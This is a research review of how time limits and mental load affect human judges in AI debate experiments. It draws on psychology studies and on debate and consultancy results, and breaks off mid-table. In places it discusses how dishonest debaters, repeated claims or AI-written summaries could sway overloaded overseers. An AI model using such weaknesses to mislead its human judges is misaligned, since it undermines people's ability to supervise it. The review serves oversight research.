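Bago and De Neys ran four such experiments. Each participant attempted eight problems like the one about the boxers, as well as eight syllogisms, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. In half of the problems of each type, the intuitive answer conflicted with the logical one.

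The first experiment told people to answer quickly. The second gave them three seconds, the third replaced the deadline with a memory task, and the fourth used both. Bago and De Neys chose three seconds because a separate group, who only read the problems and clicked an answer at random, took 2.9 seconds on the boxer type and 2.6 on the syllogisms. The deadline therefore left almost no time beyond reading.

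People nevertheless often gave the logical answer on their first attempt, quickly and with high confidence, and this hardly varied across the four experiments. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews later studies with the same result. People whose final answer is correct have usually given it at the start. Some do correct themselves on reflection, but De Neys describes this as rare. He also cites Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), who found that restricting deliberation lowered accuracy on a wide range of reasoning problems from 62 to 52 per cent, or to about five-sixths of its unrestricted level.

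If debate judges behaved the same way, a longer window would change few verdicts. One reason to doubt that they would is that educated adults have dealt with proportions and simple inferences for most of their lives, so the logical answer may have become intuitive for them, much as correct physics may have for some physicists. In the model, these people start on the correct side of zero. A judge who first meets an idea in the debate has had no chance to build an intuition for it.

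The second reason is that participants in these experiments saw the same problem twice and learned nothing new in between, whereas a debate judge reads a rebuttal. People who rarely change their minds after rereading a puzzle may change them much more often after someone points out their mistake.

The experimenters also can't be certain that the first answers involved no deliberation. De Neys concedes that dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds thinking must take to count as slow, so a critic can always ask for a shorter deadline. He replies that harder memory tasks and tighter deadlines have typically left the results unchanged.

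The same review also reports that people who give the intuitive answer to a conflict problem still tend to take longer and feel less confident than they do on a matching problem without a conflict. If judges had the same faint doubt, an experimenter could ask how confident they are and give them more time on low-confidence cases. But the doubt seems to come from some grasp of the competing principle, which a lay judge may lack. A judge who has never heard of Newton's laws could feel quite sure of the intuitive answer about the force on the coin.

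### News headlines with and without a time limit

Headlines are closer to a debate judge's material than syllogisms are, because they make claims about the world, some of them false, and readers often already have an opinion. In the main experiment of *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), 1,012 people recruited online judged whether each of 16 political headlines from social media accurately described an actual event.

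About 600 of the participants answered twice. They gave their first answer within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, and their second with no time limit and no pattern to remember. The rest answered once, without any restriction.

After reflecting, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The estimates imply that reflection cut the odds of accepting a false headline by about a third. People were more likely to believe headlines that suited their party, and reflection did not change the strength of this tendency. They gave their first answers under both a deadline and a memory task, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the errors.

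*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of a deadline alone. Participants were randomly assigned, 378 to a limit of six seconds per headline and 382 to no time limit. Everyone judged 16 true and 16 false headlines and earned five pence for each correct answer. The group with the time limit got 69.6 per cent right and the group without it got 72.7 per cent, a difference of one headline in 32.

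Sultan and colleagues then separately measured people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones and their general readiness to call a headline true. Time pressure reduced the ability from 1.44 to 1.17, on a scale like *d*′, but did not measurably change the readiness. Unlike in the earlier experiment, hurried people made more mistakes on true headlines as well as false ones.

The small gain may partly reflect how little extra time people took. In a pilot study without a deadline, the median answer took 6.9 seconds, so a six-second limit did not force most people to answer much faster. The experiment is therefore a fair test of mild time pressure on a short text, but we can infer little from it about a judge who gets two minutes for a transcript that takes ten to read.

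Both headline experiments also cast some doubt on the model's assumption that a prior opinion is only a head start. If it were, its influence should fade as people gather evidence. But Sultan and colleagues found the same partisan lean with and without the deadline, and Bago and colleagues found the same lean in first and final answers. Perhaps people had too little new evidence to outweigh the lean. Or perhaps their opinions also affected how they weighed the evidence. In that case, a judge's intuition would lower *v* as well as set *b*, and extra time would help less than the top row of the table suggests.

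In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent 110 people three news items a day on their phones for two weeks. An AI model had altered some of the items to include false information. On randomly chosen occasions, the item stayed on screen for only seven seconds, but participants could then think for as long as they liked before rating its accuracy from 1 to 5.

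Without the reading limit, people rated true items about 1.09 points higher than false ones. With the limit, the gap shrank by a quarter, to about 0.82, mainly because people rated the false items as more accurate. Unlimited thinking time evidently did not make up for what they had missed while reading. Debate judges who can deliberate freely but have to rush through the transcript could have the same problem.

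### Doctors in a hurry

Medical diagnosis is closer in length to judging a debate, since a doctor reads a written case and weighs several explanations. ALQahtani and colleagues gave 42 physicians such cases and made some of them feel pressed for time and behind schedule. According to the review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, the pressured physicians answered faster than the others and made significantly fewer correct diagnoses.

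The same review reports that two other studies did not find this. One involved 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors. The experimenters encouraged one group to consider each case carefully. They gave the other group less time and asked them to imagine working quickly in an emergency department.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that ALQahtani and colleagues manipulated how rushed doctors felt as well as how fast they worked. A doctor who believes they are falling behind may worry about the clock instead of the patient. If that worry lowered accuracy, a visible countdown could make a debate judge less accurate even when they have enough time, and removing it might help as much as giving them more time. The experiment does not separate the effect of feeling rushed from the effect of working faster.

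Another possibility is that the second experiment's fast condition still gave doctors all the time they needed. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* shows how this could happen in a much simpler task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. People were less accurate with a target of one second than with two or four, and one second was the only target they struggled to meet. A judging window may therefore only need to be long enough for judges to finish the work, since time beyond that could add very little.

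Even trained people can need minutes to judge accurately. Trueblood and colleagues cite research on technicians who screen cell samples for signs of disease. When screening time fell by about a quarter, from 5 to 3.7 minutes per slide, the share of slides the technicians reported as abnormal dropped from 10.4 to 8.3 per cent, and the rate of missed abnormalities nearly doubled, from 3.8 to 7.0 per cent. The technicians had to search a whole slide for a few abnormal cells, which is more like looking for one false step in a long transcript than judging a single sentence.

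### Time spent defending the first answer

People can also use extra time to find reasons for what they already believe. Some political psychologists think this is the normal result of deliberation when someone's identity is at stake. According to Bago and colleagues, the main evidence for this view is that people who are good with numbers tend to be more divided along party lines over climate change and gun control. But this is a correlation, and numerate people may differ from others in many ways, including how much political news they read. When Bago and colleagues varied deliberation experimentally, it did not increase partisanship.

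Sultan and colleagues found a hint that more time can instead make people more partisan. Without a deadline, participants who did better on trick questions showed a somewhat stronger partisan lean, as one would expect if they were using their skill to defend their side. This link was unclear under time pressure, but the difference between the two conditions was too uncertain to establish that more time had this effect.

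Their results on familiarity are firmer. People were much more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, and this effect was slightly stronger without the deadline, so extra time did not help them discount a misleading cue. A dishonest debater who repeats a claim until it sounds familiar might therefore benefit when the judge has more time, although nobody in this experiment was shown repeated claims.

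Merely giving a first answer can also affect the final one. Bago and colleagues ran a preliminary study with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, comparing people who answered twice with people who answered only once and without restrictions. The first answers of those who answered twice separated true from false headlines less well than the unrestricted answers did, by 0.61 on the log-odds scale. Their final answers still fell short by 0.23, even though they had all the time they wanted, so reconsidering removed a little over three-fifths of the gap.

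In the main experiment, the same thing happened with headlines that went against the reader's politics but not with headlines that matched them. The researchers do not know why. Still, asking judges for a provisional verdict after the opening statements, perhaps to measure how the debate changes their minds, could make them less willing to revise that verdict.

Researchers can adapt the two-response method to test this with arguments. In *Reasoning about climate change*, participants rated how far they agreed with arguments on a scale from 0 to 100, first immediately and then after as much thought as they wanted. A similar experiment on debate could ask one group of judges for a probability after the opening statements and again at the end, and a second group only at the end. Comparing the two groups' final verdicts would show how much giving an early answer kept judges from revising their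 view. Varying how much time judges in the second group had would then measure the effect of time without the influence of an early answer.

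## What mental load does to a judgement

A judge who has an hour to read a debate can still be overloaded. If two debaters each make four statements with three claims in each, the judge has to keep track of 24 claims, some of which are replies to others, and work out which still stand. More time allows rereading, but working memory holds only a few items at once, so the judge may forget one line of argument while following another. Mental load reduces the attention available for each part of the problem, even when no deadline cuts the judge's thinking short.

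Bago and colleagues combined mental load with a deadline in their main experiment on news headlines, but other researchers have varied load while giving everyone the same amount of time.

### Distracted readers and weak arguments

Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had students listen to a persuasive message while noting where flashes appeared on a screen. Distraction made the students agree less with strong arguments and more with weak ones. The usual explanation is that listeners mostly think of objections to weak arguments and support for strong ones, and distraction interrupts both kinds of thought. If so, mental load on a debate judge narrows the gap in persuasiveness between a good case and a poor one, which helps the debater with the poorer case.

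Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, measured how much the gap narrows. They gave 83 students a newsletter of about 657 words in favour of new university exams. Some read four strong arguments (for example, that graduates would earn more) and others four weak ones (for example, that anxiety about the exams would improve performance). Some also heard a loud conversation between two students getting to know each other while they read. Everyone had five minutes and could read the text only once. Most adults need about three minutes for a text of that length, so probably few were short of time.

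The students then rated their attitude to voting for the exams from −5 to +5. Without the conversation, strong arguments produced ratings 2.61 points higher than weak ones, but with it the difference was only 0.62 points. The distraction therefore removed about three-quarters of the effect of argument quality.

But the distracted students still assessed the individual claims well. Their ratings of how likely each promised outcome was differed by 2.10 points on an 11-point scale between strong and weak arguments, almost the same as for undistracted students (2.08). Albarracin and Wyer conclude that distracted readers can evaluate individual claims but cannot combine them into an overall attitude. Irving and colleagues worried about the same failure in their imagined debate of 100 statements.

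This result also conflicts with part of the usual explanation. If distraction worked by preventing objections, distracted readers should have found the weak claims more believable, but Albarracin and Wyer saw no sign of that.

Distracted students relied partly on their mood. Before reading, all the students had written about a happy or an infuriating experience and drunk cola or bitter tonic water, to induce a good or bad mood. A good mood raised the attitudes of distracted students by 1.79 points but, if anything, slightly lowered those of undistracted students. An overloaded debate judge might similarly rely on which debater seems more pleasant, although the experiment did not test that.

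In a further experiment, 164 students had ten minutes instead of five. The effect of argument quality was about the same with distraction (1.10 points) as without it (1.05), mostly because undistracted students paid less attention to argument quality than in the first experiment. The effect fell by more than one and a half points among them and rose by only about half a point among distracted students. Albarracin and Wyer nevertheless take the similar effects to mean that extra time overcame the distraction. They suggest that the undistracted students used the extra minutes to recall what they already believed about exams. A judge of the coin debate who did this would recall the intuitive theory.

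The two experiments used different groups of students, so they were not randomly assigned to five or ten minutes. Mood still affected the distracted students when they had ten minutes.

In the model of the judging window, mental load would reduce *v*, the average movement towards the correct answer per unit of time. With *b* = *s* = 1 and *T* = 16, halving *v* from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the chance of a correct verdict from 0.96 to 0.77. The judge would then need a window of about 57 units, three and a half times as long, to bring that chance back to 0.96.

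### Remembering that a claim was false

A judge also has to remember which claims the other debater has refuted. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, argue that this is harder than remembering which claims are true. They contrast two accounts of belief, which they attribute to Descartes and Spinoza. In Descartes's account, people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept or reject it. In Spinoza's, people accept a statement as part of understanding it, and need an extra step to reject it. If Spinoza's account is right, an interruption should make people mistake false statements for true ones but not the reverse.

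In one experiment, 35 students read made-up definitions of Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. The word "true" or "false" followed most of the definitions. On some trials a tone sounded just after that word, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. In a later test, they correctly identified 55 per cent of true definitions without the interruption and 58 per cent with it. For false definitions, the figure fell from 55 to 35 per cent. The students did not seem to have forgotten the interrupted definitions altogether, because they were no more likely to say they had never seen them than they were with uninterrupted ones.

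In a second study, students watched videos of smiling men, each labelled as truly or falsely happy. Interruption lowered the share of false smiles they identified from 65 to 35 per cent and again did not harm their memory for true ones. The label sometimes came before the face, but knowing in advance that a smile was false did not seem to help. Debate judges are in a similar position when they know that one debater is arguing for a wrong answer.

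These are small studies. In the Hopi experiment, each student gave answers for only two interrupted false definitions, so the 35 per cent figure is based on about 70 answers. The conclusion about advance warning is even weaker, because it rests on 18 students who each saw one interrupted false smile with the label first and one with the label last.

In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) tested whether the effect extends to decisions. Participants read crime reports that mixed true and false statements, then recommended prison sentences. Marsh and Yang (2017) explain that the experimenters told participants to play the role of judge, and that the way a statement was printed showed whether it was true. Some participants also had to watch for a particular digit in a stream of numbers while they read.

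| | False statements made the crime look worse | False statements made it look milder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 year |
| Reading and watching for the digit | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 years |

The false statements should have made no difference. Another of their experiments used time pressure instead of load, and it also led people to believe and use false information, this time about a college student. Load and time pressure can evidently cause the same error, perhaps because both prevent the extra step of rejecting what is false.

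Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) question how general this is. They point out that learning that a Hopi definition is false tells the reader almost nothing, since a twyrin that is not a doctor could be anything else. When learning that a statement was false did tell the reader something, interruption did not have the same effect on memory for its falsity. The key claims in a debate are usually of this informative kind. For example, a judge who learns that a rising coin needs no upward force has learned some physics.

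Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann object that most of the evidence comes from invented facts that readers could not have known anything about. They argue that when people know something relevant, they reject false statements quickly, even under load. That is reassuring for debates on familiar subjects. But on a counterintuitive question, what the judge "knows" is the intuitive theory, so the judge could reject the honest debater's true claim just as quickly.

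Mercier (2017) disputes the widespread claim that people are gullible and lists the 1990 paper among its academic sources. The 1990 experiments suggest that a debate judge who notices a refutation while busy with something else may later remember the claim but not the refutation. They do not show that people believe whatever they read.

### Load compared with deadlines and instructions

The best comparison of methods for changing how people think is *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022). Isler and Yilmaz randomly assigned 3,667 adults in the United Kingdom to 18 conditions and gave them five questions on which intuition tends to be wrong. In one question, a patch of lily pads doubles in area every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and participants have to work out how long it took to cover half the lake. The intuitive answer is 24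 days and the correct one is 47.

The load group had to remember a pattern of four dots while answering each question. The averages in the table come from the score distribution that Isler and Yilmaz report. Cohen's *d* is the difference from the control groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Condition | Average correct out of 5 | Cohen's *d* | Median time for all five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
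| Control groups | 2.2 | – | about 90 seconds |
| Remembering four dots | 1.9 | 0.19 | 78 seconds |
| Limit of 10 seconds per question | 1.6 | 0.38 | 44 seconds |
| Limit of 5 seconds per question | 1.5 | 0.46 | 37 seconds |
| Instruction to rely on emotion | 1.4 | 0.53 | 76 seconds |

Load had the smallest effect of the four. That result depends on how hard the pattern and how short the limit were, so it doesn't show that load matters less than time in general. People in the load group took nearly as long as the control groups, so hurrying probably explains little of their lower score. The deadlines increased both intuitive errors and other wrong answers, as one would expect if some people had not finished solving the problem.

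The instruction to rely on emotion had the largest effect, but some people may have given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. The instruction to rely on reason did not improve scores, and neither did making people wait 10 or 20 seconds before answering. Isler, Yilmaz and Doğruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, had already found no benefit from a delay among 1,748 people.

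Both studies found that scores improved when people had to justify their answers in writing or first received a short training on common biases. In the 2022 study, written justification increased the median time from about 90 to 389 seconds and raised scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations. The longer version of the training took more time beforehand but produced the largest gain of any method. These results favour training for debate judges over a compulsory pause, but the studies used puzzles a few sentences long, which strain memory far less than a debate transcript does.

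### Sources of load in a debate

The dots and the overheard conversation were unrelated to the task, so an experimenter could remove them without losing anything. Much of the load in a debate comes from the arguments themselves, so reducing it usually takes something useful away from the judge.

| Source of load | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long transcripts | A cap on words | May leave no room for the reply that refutes a lie |
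| Tracking who answered what | A running list of open disputes | Whoever writes the list decides what counts as answered |
| Unfamiliar terms | A short glossary that both debaters accept | More to read, and a slanted definition can favour one side |
| Switching between argument and evidence | A panel that shows the evidence beside the argument | The judge may ignore evidence that the panel leaves out |
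| Many debates in one session | Breaks and a cap on debates per session | Fewer verdicts per hour, or more judges to recruit |

Debate researchers have adopted some of these controls without testing them separately. Michael and colleagues limited the length of debaters' statements and let debaters support them with certified quotes. Because these rules applied throughout, the results cannot show how much either one helped. No published experiment appears to have varied whether human debate judges get a list of disputes, a glossary, breaks or a session cap, so the case for these controls rests on studies of other tasks.

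A list of open disputes would address the weakness Albarracin and Wyer found by helping judges combine claims they have already assessed. It could also record refutations, so that judges don't have to remember them. But a judge who keeps the list has one more thing to do while reading, and an AI system that keeps it gains influence over the verdict.

Shi and colleagues provide some evidence about the second risk. They tested two kinds of AI assistance for human raters. One showed the rater three possible answers with short reasons. The other divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers the AI was confident about. With both kinds, panels of three raters corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

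| Assistance | Correct when the AI was wrong, without help | Correct when the AI was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% |

When the AI was right, the panels' accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not have caused all of these changes. Still, the raters often had little left to work out. On one set of questions about culture, the AI had already answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions. Similarly, a judge given a finished list of disputes could stop looking for any that it omits. Letting both debaters add to the list would reduce that risk but make the list longer.

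The cost of capping verdicts per session is easier to estimate. If judges give ten verdicts per session, 600 verdicts take 60 sessions. A cap of five doubles that to 120. If every session starts with ten minutes of instructions and practice, the cap adds ten hours of paid time, not counting breaks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly judges tire. An experimenter could measure this by showing the same debates to some judges early in the session and to others late.

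### How to measure load

The simplest way to measure mental load is to ask the judge about it. The NASA Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire, has people rate their mental demand, effort and frustration, among other things. Such ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the judge, but they only measure how hard the task felt. In Albarracin and Wyer's first experiment, distracted students rated their distraction at 7.1 out of 10, compared with 3.4 for the others. The ratings differed in much the same way in the ten-minute experiment, even though distraction no longer changed the effect of argument quality there. A judge who settles early on the intuitive answer may also report little strain because they have stopped trying to follow the debate.

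A secondary task measures load while the judge works. The judge presses a key whenever a tone sounds, and a slow response suggests that the debate is taking up most of their attention. Gilbert and colleagues found that students took 577 milliseconds to respond after a definition marked false and 537 after one marked true, although the difference could be due to chance. The method misses overload between tones. It also adds to the load it measures. In the same experiment, the tone was the interruption that made people misremember false definitions. Experimenters should therefore use the method to compare debate formats in a pilot study, and leave it out when the verdicts will train an AI system.

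Attention checks, such as a question about something the transcript plainly stated, catch judges who are not reading. They are useful because inattentiveness accounts for some judging errors in debates, but an attentive judge can pass them all and still be overloaded. Isler and Yilmaz's participants picked out the right dot pattern 84 per cent of the time when it had four dots and 87 per cent when it had five on a larger grid, so their accuracy did not reflect that the second pattern was meant to be harder.

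Adapting Albarracin and Wyer's design would be more direct. The experimenter would prepare two versions of a debate, one with a sound reply from the honest debater and one with a clearly flawed reply, and show each version to different judges. If a new format or a longer transcript brings the two groups' verdicts closer together, judges are losing track of the argument's quality. This design requires twice as many debates and enough judges to compare averages, and it cannot identify which individual judges were overloaded.

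## How long judges had in debate experiments, and what it changed

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who judged puzzles, headlines or single statements. In five experiments, people judged debates, and the time they had ranged from 90 seconds to as long as they liked. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds and one argument for each answer. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had no time limit but lost points for every extra round they asked for. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) and *AI Debate Aids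 Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) fixed every debate at three rounds.

| Study | Limit on judging | Length of debate | Judge's access to the source | Correct with debate | Correct in the comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | One argument per side, up to 500 characters | Whole story while the clock ran | 70–71% | 73% (no arguments) |
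| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes per judgement | One argument and one counter-argument per side | Whole story while the clock ran | 72% | 75% (no arguments) |
| Michael and colleagues | Each extra round cost points | 2.7 rounds on average, up to 750 characters per turn | Certified quotes only | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues | Three rounds | Up to 150 words per argument | Certified quotes only | 88% | 78% (consultancy) |
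| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds, about 11 minutes per task | Three rounds | Evidence that the debaters cited | 70% | 60% (consultancy) |

(The one-turn figures are estimates, explained below. In the two-turn study, judges could also abstain, and about 7 per cent did.)

Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19. The other four experiments used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Because the stories are invented, judges can't know the answers beforehand, but few of them start with a strong wrong intuition either. These experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about questions like the one about the coin.

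### Ninety seconds with two arguments

For the one-turn study, 14 freelance writers read whole stories and argued for answers the researchers assigned them. Half of the answers were correct, and the writers did not know which. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three story excerpts of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus for every judge they persuaded. They did not see or answer the argument for the other side.

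The 194 judges, recruited on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, could take as long as they liked to read the question and the two possible answers. They then started a 90-second timer, which revealed the story and, depending on the condition, the excerpts and the arguments. Clicking on an excerpt took them to that part of the story. When the time ran out, all of this disappeared and they had 30 seconds to choose an answer. A missing answer counted as wrong.

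| What judges saw | Median time | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 69 seconds | 65–69% |
| Story and excerpts | 54 seconds | about 73% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 57 seconds | 70–71% |

Parrish and colleagues list accuracy separately for three groups of questions, and the percentages here combine those groups. The excerpts helped, but the arguments did not and may have been slightly harmful.

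The three groups differ in how the researchers chose the wrong answer. Some wrong answers had attracted earlier readers who had less than a minute with the story, others had seemed the most tempting to people who had read all of it, and about half had done both. Judges who saw only the story got 70 per cent of the questions right where only the hurried readers had found the wrong answer tempting, and 63 per cent where only the careful readers had. Parrish and colleagues had expected judges, who were also hurried, to do worse on the answers that had fooled other hurried readers, and they have no compelling explanation for the result.

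### What fits into the window

Most judges answered before the 90 seconds were up, so the limit rarely forced anyone to stop, but they still may not have had time to read everything.

At 240 words a minute and six characters per word, including the space, a judge would take about 104 seconds to read two arguments and six excerpts at their maximum lengths of 500 and 250 characters each. That is 2,500 characters, or about 417 words. The story would take another 21 minutes. Arguments had 2.4 excerpts on average instead of three, which reduces the 104 seconds to about 92 at the same maximum lengths. In the median time of 57 seconds, this judge would read about 230 words.

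The arguments also added little to the time judges took. Two full-length arguments take about 42 seconds to read at this speed, yet the median judge given them took only three seconds longer than the median judge given just the excerpts. Many judges must have skimmed the arguments, skipped them, or read them instead of searching the story. In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Judges who reported reading the excerpts were more accurate than those who didn't, but those who reported reading the arguments were not.

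Judges also had a financial reason to hurry, as long as there were more questions to answer. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right. A judge who spent one minute on each question and was right 65 per cent of the time would make an average of 41 cents per question, or $24.60 an hour. A judge who spent 90 seconds and was always right would make 55 cents per question, but only $22 an hour.

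### Sixty, ninety and 120 seconds

Parrish and colleagues tested different time limits on a separate group of 55 judges while the writers were still producing arguments. They began with 60 seconds, but several judges who had the arguments complained that they could not read them in that time. In the second round, the researchers therefore allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions, and accuracy rose only very slightly. In the third round, they allowed 120 seconds for half of the questions and 90 for the rest, and judges tended to be slightly less accurate with 120.

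They conclude that varying the window between 60 and 120 seconds made virtually no difference. Longer windows helped slightly, mostly among judges who had only the story. These judges had to find the relevant passage themselves, and extra time helps with searching, as it did for the people who looked up answers to clinical questions.

The 60-second and 120-second windows are hard to compare because they never ran in the same round. Between rounds, the writers got feedback on which arguments had worked, and the judges gained practice. The judges may also not have used the extra time. If they finished in about a minute, like most judges in the main study, raising the limit from 90 to 120 seconds would have affected only the slowest of them. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that 120 seconds may still have been too short and that judges may have rushed as much as they did with 60.

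In the main study, judges who spent longer on average were not more accurate. But this compares different people, and a slow judge may be reading carefully or struggling, so it does not show whether the same judge would be more accurate by slowing down.

### Five minutes and a counter-argument

One explanation for the earlier result was that nobody had answered the misleading arguments. In the two-turn study, new writers therefore wrote a counter-argument to each original argument. The researchers rated a sample of these counter-arguments, giving an average of 7.9 out of 10 to those supporting the correct answer and 7.1 to those supporting the incorrect one. They found that 90 per cent of the first group and 85 per cent of the second clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. Poor rebuttals are therefore unlikely to explain the two-turn study's results.

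Parrish and colleagues also set the time limit more carefully. They first had 32 freelancers judge with no time limit and without the story, then gave them the story for up to five minutes. They kept the 16 most accurate judges and looked at how long those judges had taken.

| What judges had just received | Median time | Middle half of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| First arguments or excerpts | 73 seconds | 49–101 seconds |
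| Counter-arguments or further excerpts | 56 seconds | 35–82 seconds |
| The story | 117 seconds | 54–195 seconds |

The five-minute limit is roughly the sum of the slower times for the first arguments (101 seconds) and the story (195 seconds). It was meant to leave enough time even for long or difficult questions.

With no time limit, these judges typically spent 73 seconds on the opening material alone, while the Mechanical Turk judges spent 57 seconds on similar material and the story combined. The two groups were different people and were paid differently, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that many judges in the one-turn study left much of the text unread.

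In the main experiment, judges gave one answer after the first arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each. They could also abstain. At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile only for judges less than 60 per cent sure, but this threshold later rose to 75 per cent. The table shows their second answers.

| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
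| 60% threshold, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% threshold, arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% threshold, no arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% threshold, arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Judges with arguments did no better than judges without them, and the small differences between the groups were not statistically reliable. A lack of reading time is very unlikely to explain this, since reading the arguments and excerpts took less than half of the time allowed.

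The extra time and material in the second five minutes did little to reduce mistakes either. With the 60 per cent threshold, judges who had arguments went from 72.8 per cent correct to 72.2. With the 75 per cent threshold, they went from 60.6 to 64.7, but the share of wrong answers stayed at 13.3 per cent, so the whole gain came from judges abstaining less often. Judges without arguments showed the same pattern.

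A more likely reason the arguments didn't help is that judges could consult the story, so they needed the debate less. In five minutes a judge can read about 1,200 words, roughly a quarter of a typical story, and the excerpts show which parts are worth reading. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were also close to matters of opinion.

Among judges who did not abstain, 78 per cent of those who saw arguments under the 60 per cent threshold were right, compared with 70 or 71 per cent in the one-turn study. The longer, five-minute window may not explain the difference, because the researchers had selected those judges for their accuracy and let them pass on questions they found hard.

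### A price per round

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story, only the debaters' arguments and certified quotes. They also removed the time limit and paid judges by the hour regardless of their score, so judges gained nothing by hurrying. The 19 participants, most of them university debaters, took turns debating and judging.

In each round, the judge read both debaters' statements, wrote comments or questions, and gave a probability for each answer. (The judge received both statements at the same time, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs and the delay could have given them away.) The judge then either stopped or asked for another round. A leaderboard ranked judges by their average score,

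score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. Leaving out the cost of extra rounds, a judge who ends at 50 per cent scores −1. A judge who is 80 per cent sure scores −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong. This rule gives judges the best average score when they report exactly what they believe.

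The rule also determines when a judge does better to stop. A judge who is 80 per cent sure, and whose confidence is accurate, has an expected score of 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2), or −0.72, if they stop now. Another round subtracts 0.05, so it has to raise the expected score before that deduction to −0.67, the expected score at about 82.4 per cent confidence.

| Confidence now | Confidence at which another round pays for itself |
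|---|---|
| 50% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 66.4% |
| 80% | 82.4% |
| 90% | 91.5% |
| 95% | 96.1% |

The right-hand column shows the judge's confidence in whichever answer they prefer at that point. To justify another round, judges need to expect it to change their confidence enough. They don't have to expect it to support their present choice, and if their confidence is accurate they can't expect that on average, because new evidence may go either way. For example, if a judge is at 80 per cent, a round that is equally likely to move them up to 90 or down to 70 raises their expected score by 0.047 points, which is almost exactly the penalty for holding it.

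So the penalty for a further round was small, especially for a judge who was nearly sure. Michael and colleagues set it so that judges would continue until they were either very confident in an answer or fairly certain that more debate would not help. Judges still often stopped too early, and the researchers suggest that the time and effort of judging another round also discouraged them from continuing.

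Overconfidence may have contributed. When judges were at least 95 per cent sure, they were right only 88 per cent of the time. A judge who is 95 per cent sure expects to lose 0.29 points through remaining uncertainty, so another round would seem worth at most 0.29 points, even if it settled the question. If such judges are really right 88 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 0.58 points, and they would undervalue further debate by half. A judge with a strong false intuition would undervalue it even more. Reducing the penalty for each round would not solve this, because someone who feels certain sees no point in another round even without a penalty.

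In pilot debates without any input from the judge, the debaters took turns until both agreed to end. These debates also often ended too early, because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. In the original proposal, a debate ends when one debater resigns, which relies on debaters predicting the judge's reaction better than these debaters could.

### What judges got for their rounds

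Judges chose the correct answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. A difference this large would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the two methods were equally good. Allowing for differences between judges hardly changed this. But the researchers did not assign people to debate and consultancy at random, and they added consultancy several months after the debates had begun. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were about equally accurate in debate (78 per cent) and consultancy (80 per cent).

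The average debate between people contained about 3,560 characters of argument and quotation (2.7 rounds of 1,319 characters). At the speed assumed above, that takes about two and a half minutes to read, compared with 104 seconds for the longest possible material in the one-turn study. These judges didn't have much more to read than the Mechanical Turk judges, but they got replies to each argument, answers to their own questions, and unlimited time to think between rounds, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

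Judges were right less often in consultancies than in debates, even with extra rounds. They asked for four rounds of consultancy on average and saw more quoted evidence per round than in the debates. Their main difficulty was getting a dishonest consultant to reveal the evidence against the consultant's own answer, which nobody else was there to supply.

### How wrong verdicts came about

Michael and colleagues read every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes, often more than one per debate. Their percentages all fit whole numbers of debates out of 24, and a total of 24 wrong verdicts is also consistent with the error rate, so the table adds the implied counts.

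| Tag | Share of wrong debates | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | 11 |
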